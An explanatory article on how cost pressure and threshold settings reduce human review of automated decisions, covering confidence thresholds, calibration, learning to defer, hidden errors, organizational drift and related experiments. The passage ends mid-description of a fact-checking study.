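# How cost pressure shrinks the share of automated decisions that people review

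## How automated systems decide which cases a person sees

Banks, insurers, social media companies and hospitals handle many similar cases, such as payments to screen for fraud, claims to pay or refuse, posts to remove or leave up, and scans to read. Having a person review every case is expensive, so many of them use software to give each case a score. The software settles some cases itself, based on the score, and passes the rest to staff. *Coverage* is the share of cases the software settles without a person looking at them. The *deferral rate* is the share that goes to a person, which equals one minus coverage.

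Suppose a company's software handles 100,000 cases a day and decides a case alone whenever its confidence in an answer is at least 0.95. At that setting, people review 20,000 cases a day, so coverage is 80% and the deferral rate is 20%. If a manager lowers the setting to 0.90, people review 12,000 cases a day and coverage rises to 88%. The reviewers' work falls by 40%, although the software and the cases are the same. Whether the company can defend the lower setting depends on how well the software decides the 8,000 cases that people no longer review.

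### Deciding when confident, flagging when suspicious

The company in the example uses a *confidence threshold*, a score above which the software decides alone. Machine-learning researchers call this method *selective prediction*, in which a model answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957, and notes that an abstained case can go to a human expert or a more powerful model, or can prompt further data collection.

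*GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, describes the simplest form of the rule, which accepts the model's best answer if its confidence p is at or above a threshold τ and otherwise defers. Coverage is the share of all cases that are accepted, and *selective risk* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers both, and *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, treats this as the method's central trade-off. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 result by Geifman and El-Yaniv on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their model reduced its error rate to 2% by answering only 60% of the time, with an answer counted as wrong when the true label was not among the model's five best guesses.

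The deferral threshold sits outside the model, so the operator can change the deferral rate by editing one number. *GLiDE* separates this deferral, which the operator imposes after the model has run, from an explicit "I don't know" option, which the model learns in training. Changing how often the model picks "I don't know" means changing the model.

Other organizations use the software as an alarm. The score then measures risk, and the software alerts staff to a case only if its score passes an *alert threshold*. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, a Swedish study from 2021, the software scored suspicious regions of a mammogram from 1 to 100 and marked only those above a level that the user sets in advance, 60 by default. The radiologist still has the whole image on the screen and can examine unmarked regions. But a bank investigator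 who works through a list of alerts doesn't see the transactions that raised none.

To loosen the threshold and refer fewer cases, an operator therefore lowers a confidence threshold, say from 0.95 to 0.90, but raises an alert threshold, say from 60 to 70. Both changes raise coverage. Anyone who reads in an internal memo that a company "lowered the threshold" needs to know which kind of threshold it was to tell whether referrals fell or rose.

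These designs can also be combined. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes software with two thresholds for p, the probability that a case is positive (a fraud, a match, a tumour). The software labels cases below the lower threshold negative and cases above the upper one positive, and people review those in between. If the operator raises the upper threshold to the maximum, the software no longer labels any case positive by itself. It then works as an alert system, sending every case above the lower threshold to a person. Muric and Minton also show that the gain from reviewing a case is the chance that the software's answer is wrong, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p. If review capacity is limited, an operator who cares about overall accuracy should therefore have people review the cases with p nearest 0.5.

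Staff who work from alerts depend on the system being right when it raises none. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses two terms from earlier work by Meyer to describe how operators behave with such systems. *Compliance* is how an operator responds to an alarm, and *reliance* is how the operator behaves while the system is silent and all seems well. Different factors affect the two. Experience would probably correct compliance faster, because an investigator who opens a false alarm knows it within minutes and can complain, but never sees a missed fraud. Similarly, reviewers who see only cases below a confidence threshold learn nothing about high-confidence mistakes unless someone also audits cases at random.

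### What the score has to mean

A *calibrated score* matches how often the software is right, so about 95% of the cases scored 0.95 turn out to be correct. The 8,000 cases that the company in the example stopped reviewing all scored between 0.90 and 0.95. If the score is calibrated, the company should expect the software to get between 5% and 10% of them wrong. Without calibration, it has no basis for that estimate.

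Some confidence scores carry little information about whether a decision is right. *SenseAI* (2026) reports on 1,439 machine judgements of financial sentiment that people then checked. The model's stated confidence ranged from 55% to 84% but had no meaningful relation to whether people corrected the answer. Judgements at 70% needed correction about as often as those at 60%. Lowering the threshold for automation from 70% to 60% would raise the automated share from about a fifth of cases to about nine tenths, and the operator would have no reason to think the newly automated cases were safer than those still under review.

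More often the confidence score is informative but inaccurate, and the size of the error varies with the type of work. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compared confidence with accuracy by question type. The model's confidence was 22 percentage points above its accuracy on multiple-choice questions with eleven or more options, and 5 points below it on those with three to five. A single threshold would be too lax for the long lists and slightly too strict for the short ones. Correcting the scores by question type moved two of the five mistakes that the paper examines in detail across a fixed threshold of 0.9.

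*Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) illustrates how calibration can help. Recalibrating the model changed none of its predicted labels but cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.089 to 0.033. When the calibrated score was used to choose which 70% of the 718 test records to automate, the model's F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, averaged here over the severity classes) was 0.573 on the automated records, compared with 0.522 on all records. Many of the records that would go to a person were severe or ambiguous crashes, which one would want a person to review.

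### Taking the reviewer into account

A plain confidence threshold does not account for how accurate the reviewer is. A case with a confidence of 0.80 goes to a reviewer even if reviewers get only 70% of such cases right. *Learning to defer* is an attempt to fix this by training a system to consider how well the person is likely to do when it chooses between deciding a case and handing it over. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions on samples of the expert's past decisions: a classifier that predicts the answer, and a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert should predict. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, proved that finding a good pair is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general, even for simple linear functions and even when a perfect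 pair exists. They offer an approximation that works well in their tests.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, keep the simple threshold and put the reviewer into the accounting. If c is coverage, a the success rate on cases the software settles, and h the success rate on cases people review, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

They look for the cheapest threshold at which R still meets a preset target. They then freeze that threshold and test it on cases they held back, and the system qualifies only if the lower end of R's margin of error meets the target. Any later change to the threshold requires a new test on new cases. If every review costs the same, the cheapest threshold is the one with the highest coverage among those that pass. Under this scheme, trying to save money on review becomes a problem only when the reliability target or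 the test is dropped.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 AI agents that answered audit questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Systems with similar accuracy can differ this much because one system's confidence score is better at identifying wrong answers. An outsider who knows only a company's deferral rate, or only its software's accuracy, cannot tell whether people are reviewing enough cases.

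### How the human share falls

*Coverage creep* is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term. It means a rise in coverage over time, driven by cost or volume, without matching evidence that the software decides the newly automated cases well enough. The human share can fall in several ways, and only some of them count as coverage creep.

A better model can legitimately reduce human review. If a new version separates its right answers from its wrong ones more cleanly, more cases will justifiably score above 0.95. People at the company in the example might then see 12,000 cases a day, with the same threshold and no loss of accuracy in the accepted cases. The reduction is justified if someone has measured that accuracy. Very low deferral rates can be legitimate too. Muric and Minton estimate that their record-matching system reaches an F1 above 0.985 while sending fewer than 3%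 of pairs to a person, but they had no verified answers to check against, and the estimate assumes calibrated scores and perfect reviewers.

An operator can also change how many cases people review by moving the threshold. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) call the workload saving "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology", because the operator sets it when choosing the threshold. They therefore declined to average the savings that different screening studies reported.

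After the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023 and the start of Israel's military response, violent posts surged, and Meta lowered the confidence thresholds at which its software removed content from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, described the effects in its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023. Fewer violating posts would slip through where capacity for human review was limited, but more harmless posts would be removed by mistake. The case concerned a video of the aftermath of a strike at a Gaza hospital. Software removed the video and rejected the user's appeal, and the Board noted that no person had reviewed either step. Meta intended the lower thresholds to be temporary but had not restored the old ones by December 11.

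This case doesn't fit coverage creep well. Volume was part of the cause, but Meta gave safety as its reason, and an emergency setting during a surge is defensible. The effect on the share of decisions that people review is also unclear, because some of the extra content removed would otherwise have gone to a reviewer and some would have stayed up unreviewed. An emergency setting that stayed in place after the emergency ended, with no check on the extra removals, would fit much better.

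Creep can closely resemble good practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which Google's mammography software ran in the background at two London screening services, without affecting patients. At its starting threshold, the software would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team tightened the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Follow-up on who had cancer was not yet available, so the team based the change on the recall rate and the predicted workload of the panel that settles disagreements. This is sensible in a trial that reports its results, but it would clearly be creep if an operator did the same every quarter in live use and never went back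 to check the outcomes.

A fixed cap on referrals can shrink the share of cases people review without any such decision. In Muric and Minton's formulation, the operator picks the thresholds that give the best results while keeping the number of reviewed cases within a fixed budget. Suppose the company in the example caps review at 20,000 cases a day and its volume doubles to 200,000. The deferral rate drops from 20% to 10%, and the company has to lower the confidence threshold to keep the queue within the cap. The share falls because volume grew while the staffing budget stayed the same for another year, even though nobody argued that people should see a smaller share. Unless someone tests the newly automated cases, this is the plainest form of coverage creep.

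The share of cases that people review can change even when volume and settings stay the same. Suppose the company installs a new model that gives a score of 0.95 to cases the old one scored at 0.90. The threshold remains at 0.95, and people now see 12,000 cases. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold, though nobody approved it. Drift in the incoming data can have the same effect even if the model doesn't change.

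In most of the recorded examples from breast screening, the system sent people more cases, not fewer. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a UK regional programme where the vendor's preset threshold recalled 48.3% of women. Local calibration reduced that to 13.0%, and a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled it. Kelly and colleagues found recall rates of 6.3% on an older machine and 10.9% on a newer one from the same manufacturer. Nothing in the mechanism makes increases more likely than decreases, but people probably notice increases sooner, because a tripled queue brings complaints within days and a drop of a third is easily taken for normal variation.

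*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) proposes correcting for drift by re-measuring accuracy at each confidence level on recent data and resetting the threshold to the lowest level that still meets the target. This works only if someone knows the right answers for some recent high-confidence cases. Drift of this kind begins by accident. It becomes creep when the operator notices that fewer cases are reaching reviewers and keeps it that way to save money, without checking the cases that are no longer reviewed.

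In *nominal review*, people still receive the 20,000 cases every day, but the review is too fast or too bundled to catch errors. If the reviewers in the example have 1,000 working hours a day between them, each case gets three minutes. With 100 hours, each case gets 18 seconds, and the deferral rate is still 20%. This lowers h, the reviewer accuracy in the formula from Chatrath and colleagues. At 80% coverage, every ten-point drop in h reduces the system's overall reliability by two points, which means 2,000 more wrong outcomes a day. They also calculate the weakest reviewer performance at which a system would still meet its target, which gives auditors a specific threshold to check. Nominal review is not coverage creep, because coverage has not risen, but the same budget pressure can produce it. A rule that fixes only the share of cases people must see would still let an operator save money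 by cutting the time spent on each case.

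## What theory predicts when review is costly and errors are hidden

The company in the running example could defend a confidence threshold of 0.90 if skipping reviews saved more than the extra mistakes cost. Decision theory gives an exact rule for that comparison, but the rule depends on the cost of an error, and operators usually see only part of that cost. An operator can therefore follow the rule and still send too few cases to people.

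### Where the threshold should be

C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked out the original version for machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow gave a weight to each outcome (a correct reading, an error or a refusal to answer) and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents the rule for a yes-or-no decision from a 1970 paper by Chow. If an error costs 1 and a refusal costs c, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers whenever that probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

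In this version a refusal has a fixed price, whatever happens next. But a person who receives the refused case can get it wrong too. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the rule for that situation: defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking the expert. Let p be the calibrated probability that the software is right, L the cost of a wrong decision, c the cost of a review, and h the share of such cases that reviewers get wrong. Leaving a case to the software costs (1 − p)L on average, and sending it to a person costs c + hL. The software should therefore decide alone when

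(1 − p)L < c + hL, which means p > 1 − c/L − h

All the company's figures in this section are invented. If a review costs $2, an error costs $100, and reviewers get 3% of cases wrong, the threshold is 1 − 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.95. With perfect reviewers, it would be 0.98. A real company would need different values of L for false alarms and misses, and for small and large payments, but the reasoning would be the same.

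If the company lowers the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, the software settles 8,000 more cases a day, with an average confidence of 0.925, and the company saves $16,000 in reviews. The software gets 7.5% of these cases, or 600, wrong, while reviewers would have got 240 wrong. The 360 extra errors cost $36,000, so the company and its customers together end up $20,000 a day worse off.

That loss is spread unevenly over the 8,000 cases. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which deals with one model deferring to another, shows that the penalty for a wrong deferral decision grows with the distance from the point where the two options are equally good. For the company, automating a case with a confidence of 0.94 costs $1 more than reviewing it, and at 0.90 it costs $5 more. The first small step below the right threshold therefore adds little cost, and a manager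 who lowers the threshold by one point each quarter will never see a sudden jump in cost that would show where to stop.

All of this assumes that p is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes of case. If the company's scores near the threshold are two points too high, it should set the threshold at 0.97 to get the result it wanted from 0.95.

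### What the company's books record

Many of the 360 extra errors will be *hidden errors*, mistakes in automated cases that the company never discovers because nobody checks those cases. Suppose one error in five leads to a complaint and the company records no cost for the others. The average error then costs $20 on the company's books, and the rule gives 1 − 2/20 − 0.03 = 0.87.

In the company's records, the move to 0.90 saves $16,000 a day and adds $7,200 in recorded errors, for an apparent gain of $8,800. A manager who trusted these figures would lower the threshold further, to 0.87. The move looks profitable whenever the company records less than about 44% of errors. The table shows the threshold a careful manager would choose as the share of errors recorded varies, with the true cost of an error fixed at $100.

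| Share of errors recorded | Apparent cost of an error | Threshold the rule gives |
|---|---|---|
| All | $100 | 0.95 |
| One in two | $50 | 0.93 |
| One in five | $20 | 0.87 |
| One in ten | $10 | 0.77 |
| One in twenty | $5 | 0.57 |

The calculation assumes that reviewers' errors stay hidden as often as the software's. Many companies check their staff more closely than their software, which makes people look worse by comparison than they are. If this company records every error by a reviewer but only a fifth of the software's, a reviewed case appears to cost $5 ($2 for the review and $3 for errors), and the threshold falls to 0.75.

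Better records would correct the threshold if the company itself bears the losses from unrecorded errors without tracing them, for instance when it writes off fraud losses under another heading. But customers may bear the losses instead, for instance when they accept a wrongful refusal and go elsewhere. A company that knew about every such error could still choose 0.87, because it bears only part of the loss. A regulator or a court might change that choice by making the company pay for the rest.

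An outsider who knows c and h can also use the rule to infer the cost of an error from a company's threshold. With reviews at $2 and a 3% reviewer error rate, a threshold of 0.90 makes sense only if an error costs about $29. A company that can't explain where that figure comes from probably set its threshold some other way.

### When the budget comes first

Some operators can't put a price on a review or an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative that Pietraszek formulated in 2005, in which the operator caps the error rate among automated cases and automates as many cases as the cap allows. Chow had already considered fixing the share of cases the classifier refuses and minimizing the error rate at that share. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends Chow's approach when the bottleneck is how fast someone can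 process the refused cases.

A budget cut has different effects under these two formulations. Under an error cap, a company that loses a third of its reviewers can't automate more unless its software improves, so it has to find the money or accept a backlog. If the company sets the share of refusals instead, the budget determines how many cases people review, and the error rate is whatever results.

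The double-threshold framework of Muric and Minton also takes the review budget as given. To compare budgets, they simulated 10,000 cases at a time and tried 30 values for each threshold, repeating every combination 100 times. In the simulation where the software was confident about most cases in both directions, the best F1 with 20% of cases reviewed was about 0.93. More review raised F1 further, but by less and less. Precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) rose sharply with a little review and then levelled off, and recall (the share of real cases that the system finds) rose more slowly.

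Diminishing returns are a legitimate reason to review fewer cases. An operator on the flat part of the curve can cut review substantially and lose little. However, the framework does not determine how large the budget should be. An operator can use the curve to find the best thresholds for a given budget, but this does not show that the budget is adequate.

How much review an operator keeps also depends on what it counts as success. In Muric and Minton's main formula, utility is the expected number of true positives. Taken literally, the formula lets an operator maximize utility by having the software label every case positive without review, because false positives don't reduce the total. Their simulations avoid this by keeping the upper threshold at 0.5 or higher and by reporting F1, and Muric and Minton note that an operator can substitute other measures. A company that tracked only missed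 frauds, or only customer complaints, could likewise cut the reviews that prevent the other kind of error and see no change in its figures.

### Tired reviewers and long queues

Reviewers' error rates change over time, but the threshold rule treats them as constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy women in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The paper also reports that in simple image-labelling sessions, nine people passed the attention checks but their accuracy still fell by more than ten percentage points between the first half and the second. When reviewers change like this, the best deferral rule changes with the time of day. The paper's system tracks a reviewer's recent accuracy and defers less when it drops. In tests with simulated reviewers,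 it beat systems that ignored time, but it can learn about a reviewer only from cases it has deferred and someone has later verified.

So a manager has a good reason to automate more when the reviewers are doing badly, but the same reasoning is misleading if the manager is the cause. If the company halves the time per case, so that a review costs $1, and the reviewers' error rate rises from 3% to 8%, the threshold falls to 1 − 0.01 − 0.08 = 0.91. The company can then correctly show that people should review fewer cases. But each reviewed case now costs $9 in review time and errors, up from $5, and the argument for more automation depends on errors the company caused by cutting review time.

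Deferred cases also have to wait. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of about 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023. In the paper's model, posts arrive over time, and software decides whether to leave each new post up or take it down for the moment, whether to add it to the review queue, and which waiting post goes to the next free reviewer. The only information the software has about a post is its type, such as text or video. A reviewer sees how harmful the post is and reverses the software's decision if it was wrong. The number of reviewers varies over time, and people stop viewing each post after a limited period, when reviewing it no longer achieves anything.

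A post that never gets a review causes an expected loss of r in each period of its lifetime ℓ, or rℓ in total. A post in the queue causes loss only until a reviewer reaches it, but it holds up the posts behind it. Lykouris and Weng admit a post to the queue when

β·r·ℓ ≥ Q

Here Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β is a constant that sets how long a queue to tolerate. As the queue grows, a post needs a larger expected loss to enter it.

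Lykouris and Weng compare their rule with two extreme policies in a simple setting where one post arrives in each period and the single reviewer finishes a review only half of the time. Reviewing nothing leaves the reviewer idle, and reviewing everything makes the queue grow until the reviewer reaches posts only after people have stopped viewing them. The excess loss of both policies rises in proportion to the lifetime of a post, while the excess loss of their rule rises only with the square root of that lifetime. A fixed threshold can do as badly as no review in the worst case, because every post may fall on the unreviewed side. In a simulation where the number of reviewers dropped from nine to two for a fifth of each cycle, their rule's excess loss stayed close to zero, and policies that ignored the queue did much worse.

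Delay lowers the company's threshold, as hidden errors do. If half of the harm has happened by the time a reviewer reaches a case, the review can save only $50 of a $100 error, and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.93. A well-run system would therefore defer a smaller share of cases during a surge, so such a change is not necessarily a sign of bad faith, as the earlier example of Meta's emergency thresholds shows.

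The model takes the number of reviewers as given, but in a real company someone chooses it. If a manager cuts staff, the queue gets longer, each review prevents less harm, and the rule correctly sends fewer cases to review. Congestion can justify a temporary fall in the deferral rate, but it is no longer an independent explanation if the rate stays down after the queue clears, or if the queue never clears because the company doesn't hire.

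### Learning only from the cases people see

A review settles a case and also supplies a correct answer that the operator can use to improve the software. Lykouris and Weng give an example of what can go wrong when an operator values only the first benefit. Half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the software has no data on videos yet. Videos have much shorter lifetimes, so reviewing a text post always prevents more harm today. A common type of learning algorithm assigns optimistic values to uncertain options and then picks the option with the highest value. In this setting, it almost certainly never sends a video to a reviewer, so its estimate of the harm from videos stays at zero and it leaves all of them up.

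Lykouris and Weng's remedy is a priority queue that holds one post at a time, reserved for types on which the software has too little data. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the algorithm reviewed no videos without this queue, but with it soon learned that videos were mostly harmful. Some reviews are worth doing mainly for what they teach, and a manager who judges each review by the case at hand will cut those first. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that the harmfulness of each type never changes. Fraud methods keep changing, so fraud detection would need the reserved reviews indefinitely.

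Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the general difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as their leading example. A court learns whether a defendant would skip trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the data contain no outcomes for jailed defendants. A researcher who wants to know whether an algorithm would decide better can't substitute the outcomes of similar defendants who went free, because the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the records leave out.

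They offer a partial solution, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80%. The researcher takes the defendants the lenient judge released and has the algorithm jail those it considers riskiest, until the release rate falls to 80%. The remaining defendants really did go free, so their outcomes are on record, and the researcher can compare their failure rate with that of the defendants the stricter judge released. The comparison is fair only if the two judges received similar cases, for example through random assignment.

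In a deferral system, outcomes are missing for the cases that the software decided alone. Operators have two obvious substitutes, the rate at which reviewers overturn the software on deferred cases and the number of complaints, but both can mislead. The deferred cases are the ones on which the software was least confident, so the overturn rate may not reflect its accuracy on the rest. Complaints are skewed because customers will call when the bank wrongly blocks a payment, but money launderers won't report a transfer that it should have blocked. A bank that relies on complaints therefore learns a lot about false alarms and almost nothing about misses.

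High-confidence mistakes on new kinds of cases are especially likely to stay hidden. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) says a model may need to abstain because a case is ambiguous or because it is too unlike the training data. A confidence threshold catches ambiguous cases if the score is reliable, but it can miss unfamiliar ones. For example, a model that wasn't trained on a certain type of fraud may classify a fraudulent payment as normal with high confidence. If nobody reviews such payments, the next version of the model won't learn to detect them either.

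Contraction rarely helps here, because it relies on some judges being more lenient than others, and a company with one threshold for all cases has no such variation. The company has to create it by drawing an *audit sample*, a random selection of automated cases that people check. The sample has to be large when errors are rare, so audits cost money too. Their benefit never appears on the books as a saving, because an audit that finds nothing looks like waste and one that finds errors raises the recorded cost of automation. A manager whose target is the cost per case has reason to drop audits, as U.S. Bank dropped its tests of transactions that had fallen just short of an alert.

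### Accounts of organizational drift

The arithmetic so far covers a single calculation by a manager with poor data. Research on industrial accidents also describes organizations that move toward danger over years through decisions that no one would individually call reckless.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, set out the best-known account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured everyday work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organization goes broke, the staff are overloaded, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push the work away from financial failure, and staff push it away from overload. These constant pressures both tend to move the work toward the safety boundary, which people often can't see until they have crossed it. Rasmussen argued that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the capsizing of the Zeebrugge ferry came from this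 kind of movement under cost pressure, rather than from independent failures that happened to coincide.

He also thought that layers of protection make the problem worse in one respect, because someone can weaken one layer without any visible effect while the others still hold. A company that automates decisions usually has software, reviewers, a complaints process and perhaps an audit team. Each can look redundant to the person who pays for it, because the reviewers rarely overturn the software, the auditors rarely find anything, and customers seldom complain.

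The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the loss of the space shuttle and its crew of seven in January 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets that the design did not allow for. Each time, they analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and approved further flights, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that people at NASA and its contractor mostly followed their own rules, and she argued against the popular view that managers had knowingly traded safety for the schedule. In her account, production pressure mattered because it had shaped what everyone regarded as normal.

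If Rasmussen's account applies to coverage creep, the pressure should be visible in budgets, and easing it should at least slow the creep. Vaughan's account, by contrast, suggests that a threshold of 0.90 could survive a generous budget because staff would by then think of it as the standard, and that internal memos will contain sincere technical arguments and may hardly mention money.

That last point exposes a weakness in both accounts. If memos that mention cost and memos that don't both count as evidence of drift, no memo could count against it. Both accounts also grew out of famous accidents. A researcher who works backwards from a disaster will nearly always find small compromises, but would probably also find them in organizations that had no disaster. Without studying those organizations too, nobody can say how often cost pressure leads to harm. Rasmussen gave no way to measure how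 far an organization is from the safety boundary or how fast it is moving, so an analyst who knows the outcome can call almost any history a drift.

Automated decisions are better for testing these ideas than ferries or shuttles. The errors are numerous and mostly small, so a researcher doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe. The threshold is a number, and each change to it has a date. A random audit of cases just above the threshold can also estimate their error rate, and therefore the distance to the boundary, which Rasmussen's model leaves unmeasured. If the company's software gets more than 5% of those cases wrong, the threshold is too low by the company's own figures for c, L and h.

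### What each explanation predicts

A fall in human review may come from a budget or from a better model. The two explanations lead to different expectations.

| What to look at | If budgets drive the fall | If better models drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases reviewed | Tracks the number of reviewers, even when volume grows | Falls after a new model arrives, even if staffing stays the same |
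| Checks on automated cases | Shrink or stop | Continue, since the change depends on them |
| Recorded errors | Stay flat | Stay flat or fall |
| Return to more review | Follows an outside shock, such as a regulator's order, a lawsuit or a scandal | Follows the operator's own audits when they get worse |
| Random audits of newly automated cases | Don't exist, or show the software doing worse than people | Show the software doing at least as well as people |

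We can't tell the two explanations apart from recorded errors, because flat figures fit both. Budget pressure alone wouldn't keep the figures flat, though. Suppose the software gets 1% of the company's original 80,000 automated cases wrong. Then the company makes 1,400 errors a day before the move to 0.90 and records 280 of them. Afterwards it makes 1,760, and if it still recorded 20% of them, the figure would rise by about a quarter, to 352. For the figure to stay at 280, that share has to fall to about 16%. A small cut in checking would be enough, as would a slightly more tedious complaints form. Flat records are therefore suspicious mainly when checks on automated cases have shrunk over the same period.

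A link between review and headcount is better evidence, but a company with a tight budget and excellent software would show it too. If the deferral rate drops in the month of a hiring freeze and the model hasn't changed, better software can't explain the drop. Cases where staffing rose are also useful, because an operator who set thresholds by risk would have no reason to loosen the alert threshold when investigators leave and tighten it again when new ones arrive.

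Reversals that follow an outside shock are harder to interpret. Most public documents come from investigations and lawsuits, so outsiders will tend to see the reversals that a shock caused and miss those that operators made quietly on their own. Budget pressure would produce a record full of forced reversals, but so would selective publication. A company that restored review after its own audit, without outside pressure, would be much stronger evidence against the budget explanation.

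Random audits come closest to settling whether the change is justified. The standard in the table is slightly stricter than the threshold rule requires. If a review costs $2 and an error costs $100, the company can justify automating a case even when the software's error rate is up to two percentage points above the reviewers' rate, because the saving on review offsets the cost of the extra errors. An audited error rate at or below the reviewers' 3% therefore supports the change whatever an error costs. A rate between 3% and 5% supports it only if the company can defend its $100 figure. The newly automated cases in the example have an error rate of 7.5%, which fails both standards.

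A company may cut reviews both because its model has improved and because it wants to save money. Suppose a new model would justify cutting reviews from 20,000 a day to 15,000, and the company uses its arrival to cut them to 12,000. An audit of all 8,000 newly automated cases could find an acceptably low average error rate, because the 5,000 that were safe to automate would dilute the errors in the other 3,000. The auditors would have to report the error rate separately for the cases closest to the new threshold, which were automated only to save money.

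## Experiments on datasets and with people

Researchers have tested several parts of this account in controlled experiments. They know the right answer to every case, so they can count errors that an operator would never see. This limits what the experiments can show, because hidden errors are central to the theory and the experiments have none. The experiments also don't follow an organization over years, so they can test single steps in the process but can't show coverage creep itself.

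### How errors rise with coverage

With a labelled dataset, a researcher can try every threshold and plot the error rate among automated cases against coverage. The curve usually rises, because the software handles its highest-confidence cases first. Each point is an average over all automated cases, which makes the latest additions look safer than they are. In the running example, the software gets 1% of the company's first 80,000 cases wrong and 7.5% of the next 8,000, but the curve rises only from 1% to 1.6%. A manager who reads "1.6% errors at 88% coverage" could easily miss how often the software gets the added cases wrong.

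Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, plotted accuracy against coverage for five public datasets, with a separate curve for each group of cases. One dataset contains about 412,000 pairs of sentences, and the software has to judge how the sentences in each pair are logically related. Models tend to use negation words as a shortcut, so the researchers grouped the pairs by the right answer and by whether a negation word is present. The table shows accuracy for the two groups on which the software did worst.

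| Group | Software answers everything | Software answers the half it is surest of |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 65% | 75% |
| Second-lowest accuracy | 77% | 95% |

Deferring half of the cases cut the error rate from 23% to 5% in one group, but only from 35% to 25% in the other. The software was often confident and wrong about the second group, so a confidence threshold can't catch those mistakes. In a medical example from Jones and colleagues, software looks for fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest tube, so the software can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients nobody has diagnosed or treated yet.

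To explain the pattern, Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which is the software's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. If F(m) is the share of cases with a margin of m or less, accuracy among the answered cases at threshold τ is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

The numerator counts confident right answers, and F(−τ) counts confident wrong ones. They prove that if the margins follow a common type of symmetric distribution, such as the bell curve, a stricter threshold raises accuracy when the software is right on at least half of all cases and lowers it otherwise. This fits their result on a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the software had to identify hair colour. In the worst group, it was right less than half the time, and its accuracy fell further as the threshold became stricter.

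The accuracy gap between groups tends to widen as coverage falls. Coverage creep would usually narrow the gap, but mainly by making decisions worse for the groups that the software had served well. In the sentence dataset, when coverage rises from half of the cases to all of them, accuracy falls by 18 points for the better-served group and 10 points for the worst-served group. The wider gap at low coverage undermines the assumption that a high threshold protects everyone. A single error rate for all automated cases would hide this gap, so auditors need separate rates by group.

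Jones and colleagues largely corrected the pattern by training the software to do as well as possible on the group it handled worst. After this training, a stricter threshold improved accuracy in every group. The method requires group labels during training, which an operator may not have.

### Automating only the confident cases

Measuring how well people handle the cases they receive requires more than a dataset. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this with fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In July 2024 they recruited 1,501 people in the United States, who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia as true or false. Participants saw a calibrated estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that the statement was true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of a $20 prize.

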